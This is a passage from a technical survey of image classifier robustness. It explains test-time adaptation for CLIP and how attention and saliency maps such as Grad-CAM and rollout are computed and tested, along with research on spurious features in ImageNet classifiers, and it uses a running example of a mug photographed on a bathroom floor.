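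The effect is easiest to follow when only the final layer has changed. That layer multiplies the features by its weights and adds up the results, so averaging the two models' weights gives the same scores as averaging their outputs. Suppose the original model gives the bathroom picture 5.0 for "coffee mug" and 3.0 for "toilet seat", while the tuned model gives 4.0 and 4.6. The averaged scores are 4.5 and 3.8, so the answer is "coffee mug". When the original model is wrong by a small margin and the tuned model is right by a large one, the average keeps the tuned model's answer.

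When fine-tuning changes every layer, this exact equivalence no longer holds. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless network, but averaging presumably works here because the tuned network started from the original weights. Wortsman and colleagues report that averaging gave much better accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on shifted test sets, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed high.

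### Adapting to each picture as it arrives

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model's answers while it is in use, with no labels. One common method, TPT, makes many altered views of a picture, such as random crops, and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident. It then adjusts the text that accompanies the class names to reduce the entropy of the average answer,

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out and low when one class dominates. With two classes, it is 0.69 for an even split and 0.33 for a 90/10 split.

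Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 such methods on the same mid-sized CLIP model.

| Method | What it does | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Zero-shot CLIP | 66.7% | 60.9% | 47.9% |
| TPS | Shifts each class's text vector | 70.3% | 64.0% | 58.4% |
| DoTA | Keeps running statistics of earlier pictures | 70.7% | 63.7% | 58.4% |
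| ZERO | Takes a vote among the confident views | 68.9% | 63.3% | 56.1% |
| C-TPT | Adjusts the text, with a constraint meant to keep confidence realistic | 65.9% | 60.0% | 46.8% |

TPS did best on ImageNetV2, with a gain of about 3 points. But it gained slightly more on ImageNet, so the gap between the two sets grew from 5.9 to 6.3 points. On these photographs, adaptation seems to make CLIP a slightly better classifier in general without correcting for the differences between the two sets.

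Most of the benefit comes from the extra views. Increasing their number added 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS, and ZERO does well without adjusting the model. Repeating TPT's adjustment 20 times instead of once added about 4 points but took 15 times as long.

Crops might well help with the mug, which fills only about 2% of the network's square input, because a crop that lands on the mug makes it larger. But a crop that lands on the toilet could give a more confident answer, and lowering the entropy would then strengthen the error. Huang and colleagues didn't test ObjectNet, so the size of either effect on household pictures is unknown. Adaptation can also fail badly. On digitally distorted pictures, two of the methods reduced accuracy from 25.5% to below 5%.

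### Comparing the scores of newer models

Several groups have trained CLIP-style models on larger public datasets. *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* gives results for two of these models, which used smaller input images than the best 2021 model.

| Zero-shot model | Input size | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 336 pixels | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% | 77.1% |
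| OpenCLIP H/14 | 224 pixels | 78.0% | 70.8% | 69.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenCLIP G/14 | 224 pixels | 80.1% | 73.6% | 73.0% | 69.3% |

OpenCLIP G/14 was trained on about two billion pictures, five times as many as CLIP. It scores 3.9 points higher than CLIP on ImageNet but less than a point higher on ObjectNet, and lower on ImageNet-A. Its smaller input images may make small objects harder to recognise, or the private collection OpenAI used to train CLIP may suit these tests better. Either way, a higher ImageNet score doesn't guarantee a matching gain on household objects, even among models of the same kind.

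These models are no longer new, so 73% is not the current limit on ObjectNet. Meta released the newer image models Perception Encoder and DINOv3 in 2025. Comparing them takes care because Perception Encoder can label pictures zero-shot, whereas DINOv3 learned from pictures without captions and needs a final layer trained on labelled examples in its basic form. If those examples come from ImageNet, DINOv3's score reflects the kind of fitting to ImageNet that raised CLIP's accuracy there and lowered it on ObjectNet.

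Multimodal chat models also learn from web data. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models on digitally altered pictures. On a set of general questions, strong darkening lowered the scores of nine of the models by an average of only 1.6 points, while mild "glass" blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than most of the strongest distortions did, though it may also have changed the correct answer to some questions about position.

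The questions were multiple-choice, and the models got 38 to 45% of them right without a picture. Because they could answer so many from the text alone, their accuracy could fall less when the picture got worse. Naming the mug on the bathroom floor from a long list of objects would depend much more on the picture, so darkening may reduce accuracy on that task by more than the small loss seen here.

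## How attention maps are made and tested

If a classifier labels a picture of a mug on a bathroom floor "coffee mug", it may have relied on the mug or on something else in the picture. The label is correct either way, so accuracy can't distinguish the two cases. Attention maps are meant to distinguish them by colouring each part of the picture according to how much it affected the output.

The term "attention map" refers to two kinds of map. A gradient-based map shows which parts of the picture raised the score of one class, such as "coffee mug". A map of attention weights shows how much a vision transformer drew on each image patch when combining them, and it is the same for every class.

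### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a gradient-based method for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces feature maps, which are small grids of numbers that record how strongly each learned pattern appears at each place in the picture.

Let y be the raw score of the chosen class and Aₖ(i, j) the value of feature map k at position (i, j). The gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all Z positions, which gives each feature map a single weight:

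αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with four positions. The first responds to handles and has the values [[4, 0], [0, 0]], so there is a handle at the top left. The second responds to white porcelain and has the values [[0, 0], [0, 3]]. For "coffee mug", their weights are 0.5 and −0.2. The weighted sum is

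0.5 × [[4, 0], [0, 0]] − 0.2 × [[0, 0], [0, 3]] = [[2, 0], [0, −0.6]]

and the finished map is [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. The porcelain lowered the score for "coffee mug", but the map leaves that corner blank, just like the two corners that had no effect.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those places probably belong to other objects, and because the maps located objects less well without this step. They reverse the sign of the gradient to show the evidence against a class. The weights in the example then become −0.5 and 0.2, and the map becomes [[0, 0], [0, 0.6]].

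Averaging the gradient loses nothing in networks like ResNet-50, which average each feature map and then compute the score as a weighted sum of the averages. In these networks, the gradient is the same at every position in a feature map, and the values before ReLU add up to the score, apart from a constant (2 − 0.6 = 1.4 in the example). In a network with more layers after the feature maps, the gradient can vary by position. If it were +1 at the top left and −1 at the other three positions, the average would be −0.5. The handle's value of 4 would become −2, which ReLU would set to zero, even though a stronger handle would have raised the score.

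The maps are also coarse. ResNet-50's last grid has 7 × 7 positions for a 224-pixel picture, so each position covers a square 32 pixels wide. The mug is only 34 pixels across, so when the map is enlarged to the size of the picture, the map's highlight can easily spread onto the tiles and the soap dispenser.

To check whether the maps locate objects, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted region. The network VGG-16 labelled 69.6% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly. Both the label and the box were right for 43.5% of the pictures, or about 62% of those labelled correctly. A wrong box doesn't prove that the map is wrong, because if a network recognises a dog by its face, an accurate map highlights only the face.

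One test of Grad-CAM covers patches of each picture in turn and measures how much the class score changes. Over 2,510 pictures, the rank correlation between these changes and Grad-CAM's values averaged 0.254. This is weak agreement, though higher than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method.

### Attention weights and rollout

A vision transformer usually adds one extra element, the class token, to the image patches and computes its answer from that token's final state. In each layer, the class token and every patch draw information from all the others in proportions called attention weights, which add up to 1. The simplest attention map shows the class token's weights in the last layer. By that layer, each patch's vector also contains information from other patches, so a high weight on a patch showing a mug may partly reflect the patches around it.

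Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to follow the information back to the original patches. Each layer adds its new mixture to what was there before, so rollout counts the old content and the mixture as half each:

A = 0.5 · W + 0.5 · I

W holds the layer's attention weights, averaged over the several sets of weights (heads) that work side by side. I is the identity matrix, which stands for the old content. Multiplying the matrices of all L layers gives the share of each original patch in the final class token:

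rollout = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

A transformer might have two layers and two patches, one showing the mug and one showing tile. In the first layer, the mug's patch draws only on the tile's patch, while the tile's patch and the class token each draw only on themselves. In the second layer, the class token gives 0.8 of its attention to the mug's patch and 0.2 to the tile's. A map of the last layer would make the mug look four times as important as the tile.

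Rollout reverses the order, giving the tile a larger share than the mug. After the first layer, the mug's patch is half mug and half tile. In the second layer, half of the class token's content carries over from before, 0.4 comes from the mug's patch, and 0.1 comes from the tile's. The mug's share is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the tile's is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on language models. In a six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, they blanked out one word at a time and measured the effect on the answer. The last layer's attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, and rollout had 0.71. In a model that judged whether a text was positive or negative, they compared the maps with gradients instead, and no method had a correlation above 0.14.

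Rollout accounts only for how the network mixes patches and ignores everything else the layers compute. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words like "influence" only for what rollout calculates, not for what happens to the network's internal states. According to the overview *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), it is still an open question whether attention weights count as an explanation.

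Rollout gives only one map per picture, which is a more basic limitation for checking labels. The maps for "coffee mug" and "toilet seat" are identical, so they can't show which object led to which label.

### Maps of a transformer for a single class

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made rollout specific to a class. Their method works as follows:

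1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and every other class 0.
2. Pass the relevance back through the network. Each layer divides an output's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If two inputs added 3 and 1 to an output with relevance 1, they get 0.75 and 0.25.
3. Where a layer combines two sets of numbers, rescale the results so that the total relevance stays the same.
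4. Multiply the relevance of each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. Set negative products to zero and average over the heads.
5. Add the identity matrix and multiply the layers together, as in rollout.
6. Take the class token's row, arrange its 196 patch values in a 14 × 14 grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the picture.

Step 4 makes the map depend on the class. An attention weight that raised the score for "toilet seat" and lowered the score for "coffee mug" has a negative gradient for "coffee mug", so it is left out of the mug's map. As with Grad-CAM, the map omits evidence against a class. A more recent variant, *GMAR* (2025), keeps ordinary rollout but uses gradients to weight each head.

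### Randomising the network

A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on an ImageNet-trained Inception-v3, replacing the weights from the output back through 17 blocks of layers and comparing the maps before and after.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
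|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how strongly each pixel affects the class score | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the last feature maps, as described above | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient but drops negative values on the way back | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation | Failed |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank picture and the real one | Mixed |
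| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value | Mixed |

Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when the whole network was randomised. For the two methods with mixed results, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks had been randomised, but the positive and negative values were soon scrambled. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken these maps for those of a working classifier.

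Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how similarity is measured. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns in two images. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps from Inception-v3 stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and coarse, so they may score as similar even when the highlighted area moves.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained small networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. Grad-CAM's maps changed and broke into disconnected pieces, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

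The failing maps look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. On a photograph of a mug, an edge detector would trace the rim and the handle, which are the parts a person would expect a classifier to use.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the weight test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. The test isn't sufficient, because a program that used the network's weights to generate a random pattern would pass without explaining anything. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a transformer designed to make each patch's contribution visible, and the model's maps changed a great deal. This result rules out the failure of Guided Backpropagation but doesn't establish that the highlighted patches were the ones that mattered.

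### Deleting what the map highlights

A more direct test is to remove the highlighted pixels and see whether the classifier still classifies the picture correctly. Chefer and colleagues masked between 10% and 90% of each ImageNet validation picture, starting with the pixels their map ranked highest, and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve. Accuracy should fall quickly if the map is good, so a smaller area is better.

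The second test removed the lowest-ranked pixels first. Accuracy should then stay high if the map is good, so a higher figure is better. Run in reverse, this is an insertion test, which starts with an almost empty picture and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. A third test compared the maps with outlines people had drawn around the objects. All the results are for one vision transformer.

| Map | Highest-ranked pixels removed first | Lowest-ranked pixels removed first | Pixels that agree with the object's outline |
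|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention weights | 24.0 | 45.6 | 67.8% |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 73.5% |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to the transformer | 34.1 | 41.5 | 64.4% |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 17.0 | 54.2 | 79.7% |

The new method did best on all three tests, although rollout came within about a point of it when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first. Grad-CAM's poor result is weak evidence of how well it works on convolutional networks, because a transformer has no final convolutional layer, so Chefer and colleagues had to apply it to the last attention layer instead.

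The last column measures agreement with the object's outline, which is different from what the other two measure. If a transformer recognised mugs by the tables under them, a faithful map would highlight the table and score badly against the mug's outline. Agreement with outlines is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if the network relies on the object.

Deletion can also mislead, because pictures with blacked-out holes, like cut-out objects on plain black, are unlike the photographs the classifier learned from. Accuracy may fall because of the holes themselves rather than what they hide. Suppose blacking out the highlighted fifth of each picture lowers accuracy from 80% to 30%, and blacking out randomly placed patches of the same size and shape lowers it to 60%. Then 20 of the 50 percentage points would have been lost wherever the holes were.

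The hole left by deletion can also reveal what the object was, much as the repaired areas did when Xiao and colleagues removed objects from their backgrounds. If a map closely follows a mug's edge, for example, deletion leaves a mug-shaped silhouette.

A test called remove-and-retrain reduces the mismatch by deleting the highlighted pixels from the training pictures too and training a new classifier on the edited pictures. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applied the test to its own maps and found that accuracy fell steeply as more pixels were deleted. But the test measures how much information about the class the deleted pixels held, which is not quite the same as what the original classifier used, because the new classifier can learn other features. If the original relied only on handles and the map correctly highlighted them,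 the new one could learn to use rims and stay accurate, so a faithful map would fail the test.

### Planting a false clue

Nobody knows for certain which features an ordinary classifier relies on, so there is no correct map to compare an attention map with. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by planting a spurious feature. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital's text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training pictures of one class.

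They then added the same feature to pictures of other classes. If about 85% or more of the answers switched to the planted class, the network clearly relied on the feature. Networks trained without the feature switched less than 10% of the time. An ideal map for a network that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag. The table uses SSIM to show how similar each method's map is to this ideal map, and values above 0.75 mean high similarity.

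| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. On the dog photographs, however, they highlighted it almost as strongly when the network did not use it, except for the plain gradient, which highlighted it slightly more strongly. These methods may highlight text because it has sharp edges, whether or not the network uses it. A highlighted object is therefore weak evidence that the network used it, unless the same method leaves that object blank for a network known not to use it. None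 of the methods reliably revealed when the network relied on the blurred background.

Attention maps are less helpful to someone who doesn't know about the tag, because maps of pictures without a tag can't highlight it. The same would happen with household photographs if a classifier relied on tabletops to recognise mugs. Its map of the bathroom picture couldn't reveal this, because there is no table in the picture.

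Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. For classifiers that relied on a planted feature, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people had been told what to look for. The median fell to 2 only for people who knew about the feature and had a different tool, which measures how much the classifier's answer depends on a concept the user specifies.

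The study didn't include Grad-CAM or any transformer map, so those might do better. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the spurious feature is unknown, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some explanations may be effective.

### Bright spots on empty background

Maps of attention weights also have a flaw that can be mistaken for reliance on the background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that large transformers often produce a few patches with vectors much longer than the rest. In DINOv2, about 2% of patches had vectors roughly ten times as long. These patches were mostly in plain areas that resembled their surroundings, such as a wall or sky, and showed up as bright spots in the attention maps.

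Darcet and colleagues tested what outlier patches contained by training simple classifiers on the vector of a single patch. The classifiers predicted a patch's position correctly 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches, but only 22.8% for outliers. Outliers had much more information about the picture as a whole. A classifier given one outlier identified the model of a car correctly in 85.2% of pictures, compared with 10.8% when given one ordinary patch.

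The transformer seems to reuse uninformative patches to store information. A bright spot on the bathroom tiles could therefore mark where it stores information about the mug, so the spot doesn't show that the transformer relies on the tiles.

The remedy is to give the network spare elements, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the picture. Training with one register was enough to remove the visible spots. Registers hardly affected accuracy, and DeiT-III, a transformer trained on labelled pictures, scored 84.7% on ImageNet with and without them. Darcet and colleagues also used the networks' features to find objects without labels. On one collection, registers raised the success rate from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III and from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2, but lowered it slightly for OpenCLIP, even though they made its maps smoother too.

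Newer work has made the fix easier to apply. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds a register to an already trained network and finds that using more than one makes almost no difference. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four registers in its design and shows clearer attention maps than DeiT-III's. It attributes the improvement to the registers together with a change in how the network encodes position. Anyone using an older transformer still needs to check for these spots before interpreting its maps.

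### Blurred and badly lit photographs

Many personal photographs are blurred or dim, which changes the maps as well as the labels. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, applied Grad-CAM to sharp pictures and to blurred copies of them. The two maps differed more as the blur increased. In one picture of a man with a fish, the area highlighted for "fish" moved from the fish to the man.

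Shifting a picture's colours also changed the maps, though less than blurring did. Shifts towards orange had a larger effect than shifts towards blue, which matters for photographs taken in rooms with yellowish lamps. Maps of outdoor scenes also changed as the researchers darkened the pictures from day towards night. Fine-tuning a network on blurred pictures improved its labels but left its maps far from the original maps.

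Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a network to reproduce the sharp picture's map as well as the correct label. In simplified form, training minimises

L = L_label + ω · L_map

L_label is the error in the label, L_map is the squared difference between the network's map of the blurred picture and an ordinary network's map of the sharp one, and ω sets how much the map counts. This training improved both accuracy and the maps' similarity to the originals. In a study, 32 people rated how well maps of blurred pictures represented the label. The average ratings were 3.1 to 5.0 out of 10 for maps from ordinary networks and 6.0 to 7.2 for maps from networks trained this way. Maps of the sharp pictures averaged 7.8.

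Zhang and colleagues call a map faithful if it resembles the map of the sharp picture, which they assume is correct. But blur may have hidden the fish's scales and fins, so that the network relied on the man holding it instead. If so, the map that shifted to the man was accurate, and they acknowledge that such maps show which parts of the blurred picture are important to the network. Training a network to produce a particular map also makes that map weaker evidence, because the network may learn to produce the expected map without relying more on the object. People's ratings can't be used to check what the network relied on, since the raters judged whether the map fitted the label and had no way of knowing what the network had used.

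## What attention maps show about the features classifiers use

An attention map can only show a spurious feature that is in the picture, so researchers looking for such features start from all of a class's training pictures. A program finds patterns that raise the class's score, maps show where they are, and people judge whether the patterns belong to the object. A separate test then checks whether the patterns change a classifier's answers.

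### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched 232 ImageNet classes, most of them chosen because several models did especially well or badly on them. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, since people find the features of such networks easier to interpret. The network's last layer combines 2,048 features into a score for each class. The importance of feature j for class i is

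importance = r̄ⱼ × wᵢⱼ

Here r̄ⱼ is the feature's average value over the pictures the network assigns to the class, and wᵢⱼ is the feature's weight for that class. A feature that averages 2.0 on pictures labelled "drake" and has a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to a typical drake's score. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important features for each class, 1,160 in total.

Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each feature. They saw the five pictures in which it was strongest, maps of where it was active, and copies of the pictures edited to strengthen it. The edited copies helped when a map was ambiguous. For example, one map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the edited copy showed that the feature responded to the wires. A feature counted as spurious if most workers said it belonged to the background or to a separate object. In total, 160 features were spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes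 had at least one.

To find out whether ordinary classifiers rely on these features, Singla and Feizi added random noise z to the places marked by a map m:

x′ = x + σ (z ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ means that the noise at each pixel is multiplied by the map's value there, so the picture x hardly changes where the map's value is near zero. With σ = 0.25, people can still see what is in the picture. A standard ResNet-50 labelled 95.4% of the drake pictures correctly. Noise on any one spurious feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any one core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

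These drops probably overstate the network's reliance on water in a typical drake picture. Singla and Feizi tested each feature on the 65 training pictures in which it was strongest, so the water was unusually prominent. Besides hiding the water, the noise adds a texture of its own, which the network may treat as evidence for another class.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 of them. A feature can be spurious for one class and core for another. For example, one that seems to respond to mountains is spurious for "ski" and "marmot" but core for "volcano".

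They also tested 42 models and found that zero-shot CLIP transformers were highly sensitive to spurious features. This is surprising because CLIP does well on ObjectNet, but ObjectNet's photographs contain no artificial noise.

### Fifteen classes with no core feature

The workers judged all five features to be spurious for 15 of the 1,000 classes, including "ski", "sunglasses", "swimming cap" and "hockey puck". For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) had workers trace the objects in 19,847 pictures of these classes, and compared the results with 20 more typical ImageNet classes, mostly animals and vehicles.

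They used the outlines to remove the object by painting it grey, painting a grey box over it, or filling the box with a neighbouring piece of background. With each method, a small vision transformer still gave more than half of the pictures their original label, several times the rate for the typical classes. The two box methods hide even the object's silhouette, which remains visible when only the object is painted grey, so the surroundings alone must often be enough for the label.

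Moayeri and colleagues also measured how well Grad-CAM's highlighted area A overlaps the object's outline B:

overlap = area in both A and B / area in A or B

The overlap was lower for the 15 hard classes than for the typical ones, which suggests that the background matters more for the hard classes. But the hard classes also have smaller objects, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid lowers the overlap for small objects even when the highlight is in the right place, a problem the removal test doesn't have. If a highlight extends 31 pixels beyond a square object on every side, the overlap is 112² / 174², or 41%, for an object 112 pixels wide, but only 34² / 96², or 13%, for the 34-pixel mug on the bathroom floor.

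Many of the hard objects are also off-centre, and the standard centre crop sometimes removes them completely, leaving only the surroundings as evidence for the label. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that most objects in ImageNet are large and central, and that the background tends to contain stronger spurious cues when the object is small or off-centre. A classifier may therefore have learned to use the surroundings in cases such as a small mug near the edge of a phone picture.

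### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Removing an object or adding noise produces unrealistic pictures. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers on real photographs that contain a spurious feature but not the object associated with it, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird.

They first split each class's score into components,

zₖ = c + α₁ + α₂ + …

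where c is a constant and each α measures one way in which a picture differs from the class's average picture. For "hummingbird", one component was high for pictures with a feeder, which was visible in 15% of the class's training pictures. For each component, a program altered a plain grey image to make the component as large as possible. The researchers then kept the ten components per class whose altered images the network assigned to the class most confidently.

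A researcher marked a component as spurious if the altered image showed mainly something other than the object, the five training pictures with the highest values contained that thing, and Grad-CAM highlighted it more than the object. A second person checked the decisions. Labelling all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours, and the two agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

For each of 100 of these features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs from Open Images, a public collection. Classifiers labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. A photograph of a feeder alone has no correct label among the 1,000 classes, so any label is wrong. But some of the feeders had bees on them, and classifiers still labelled these photographs "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

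The models were compared by AUC, which measures how often a model gives a class a higher probability on a real picture of that class than on a picture with only the spurious feature. An AUC of 1 means the model always ranks the real picture higher, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC | AUC after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
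| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | About 21,000 ImageNet classes, then fine-tuned on the 1,000 | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Two billion web pictures with text, then fine-tuned on the 1,000 | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

The two ConvNeXt-L rows suggest that training on more classes helps. The larger set includes classes for some of the spurious features, such as bird feeders and flags, so the network had learned to classify them separately.

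Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen classifiers gave it the wrong label, so, as with ImageNet-A, the scores don't measure how often photographs of bird feeders cause this error. One of the four was a smaller ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet, which may have made the set harder for the ConvNeXt-L in the first row.

The last column is for SpuFix, a correction that needs no retraining. It subtracts a spurious component from the class's score only when the component is positive. If 4 of a "hummingbird" score of 8 comes from a feeder, the corrected score is 4. Accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.1 points for the large models. The correction only covers features that someone has already found. It raised the AUC of models with broader training very little.

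Newer models that combine pictures and text may have similar weaknesses. *SpurLens* (2025) tested several of them on the same 100 classes, using a language model to suggest 32 possible spurious features per class. For the great white shark, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy differed by 14 points between the pictures with the most and the fewest other fish. But the table this figure comes from lists only the largest of the 32 differences. With 50 pictures in each group and an accuracy near 90%, chance alone could produce a largest difference of about 12 points if the 32 comparisons were independent, so a 14-point difference for one class is weak evidence that the feature affects accuracy.

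All the searches on ImageNet's features used adversarially trained ResNets. Moayeri (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, found that these networks use the background more than ordinary ResNets do. The searches may therefore overestimate how many classes are affected in ordinary classifiers. Tests on ordinary networks are better evidence, and they confirm that at least some of the features matter in those networks too.

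### Comparing people's maps with networks' maps

If people and a network rely on the same parts of a picture, the network might be recognising the object for sensible reasons. But the measured agreement depends on how researchers determine which parts matter to people. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) compared Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network with human data collected in three ways: recording where people looked while categorising a picture, asking them to look deliberately at the relevant areas, and having them mark those areas by hand.

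For pictures of single objects, the areas people marked by hand best matched the network's maps. For indoor scenes, natural eye movements gave the poorest match. For landscapes, all three methods matched equally poorly. A low score for a picture of a bathroom might therefore result from the use of eye tracking rather than from anything the network does.

Eye movements are an imperfect guide to what people need for recognition. Müller and colleagues note that people tend to look at faces and at the centre of a picture even when these are irrelevant, and that they can often categorise a scene without moving their eyes. Blank areas also mean different things on eye-movement maps and network maps. People see sharply only near the point they are looking at, whereas a convolutional network processes the whole picture, so a blank area on its map means only that the area contributed little to the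 answer.

In *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2022), Fel and colleagues compared 84 ImageNet-trained networks with people and found that the more accurate networks were less like people in which parts of an object they used. A high ImageNet score therefore doesn't show that a network uses the same parts as people do. Fel and colleagues also trained networks to match people's attention maps, which improved both the match and the networks' accuracy.

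### Training networks to produce better maps

Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, tested whether training a network to focus on objects helps with pictures of other kinds. They trained a ResNet-50 on about 25,000 photographs from COCO, which come with object outlines. On every fifth pass through the photographs, they computed a Grad-CAM map for each one and checked whether its highest point was on the object:

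- If it was, the network kept only the features inside the area that the map highlighted.
- If it wasn't, the network kept only the features inside the object's outline.

The trained network's maps had their highest point on the object more often, but its accuracy on new COCO photographs was almost unchanged, at 62.04% against 61.87%. On six collections of computer graphics, clip art, infographics, paintings and drawings, its accuracy averaged about 51%. This was an average relative improvement of 2.56% over the ordinary network, or only about 1.3 percentage points. None of the six collections consists of ordinary photographs, so the improvement is weak evidence about accuracy on phone pictures.

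In a survey, people also preferred the new network's maps for 67% of the pictures. But Zunino and colleagues included only pictures where the new map was better by their automatic measure, so the survey can't show how often people would prefer the new maps in general. They also warn that applying the method on every pass would make the network ignore context completely and lower its accuracy.

Singla and colleagues used their ImageNet maps in a similar way, adding noise outside the core features during training. Accuracy on test pictures with noise in those areas rose by 12 points, and accuracy on ordinary pictures rose by 0.58 points. The first gain may come partly from training on the same kind of noise used in the test. As an example of useful context, Singla and colleagues cite the flame of a match, which can be bright enough to hide the matchstick but is still a good reason to answer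 "matchstick".

In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (August 2026), Ponnock tested whether a network that copies another's attention maps also gains its ability to handle unfamiliar pictures. The network being copied, called the teacher, was a small vision transformer that had learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. One group of new networks started with the teacher's weights and was fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Another started with random weights and learned both to predict the labels and to match the teacher's attention maps.

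The copying worked almost perfectly. Ponnock measured the difference between two sets of attention weights p and q as

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

which is 0 when they are identical. The average difference from the teacher was 0.017 for the networks that copied its maps and 1.65 for the fine-tuned ones, although the latter had started with the teacher's own weights.

The table shows accuracy on shifted pictures as a percentage of accuracy on ordinary ones, averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and two collections of sketches and other renditions.

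| Run | Fine-tuned | Copied maps, stopped early | Copied maps, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.4% | 43.7% (after 145 passes) | 49.0% |
| 2 | 49.1% | 45.9% (after 220 passes) | 49.0% |
| 3 | 49.6% | 47.8% (after 290 passes) | 48.5% |

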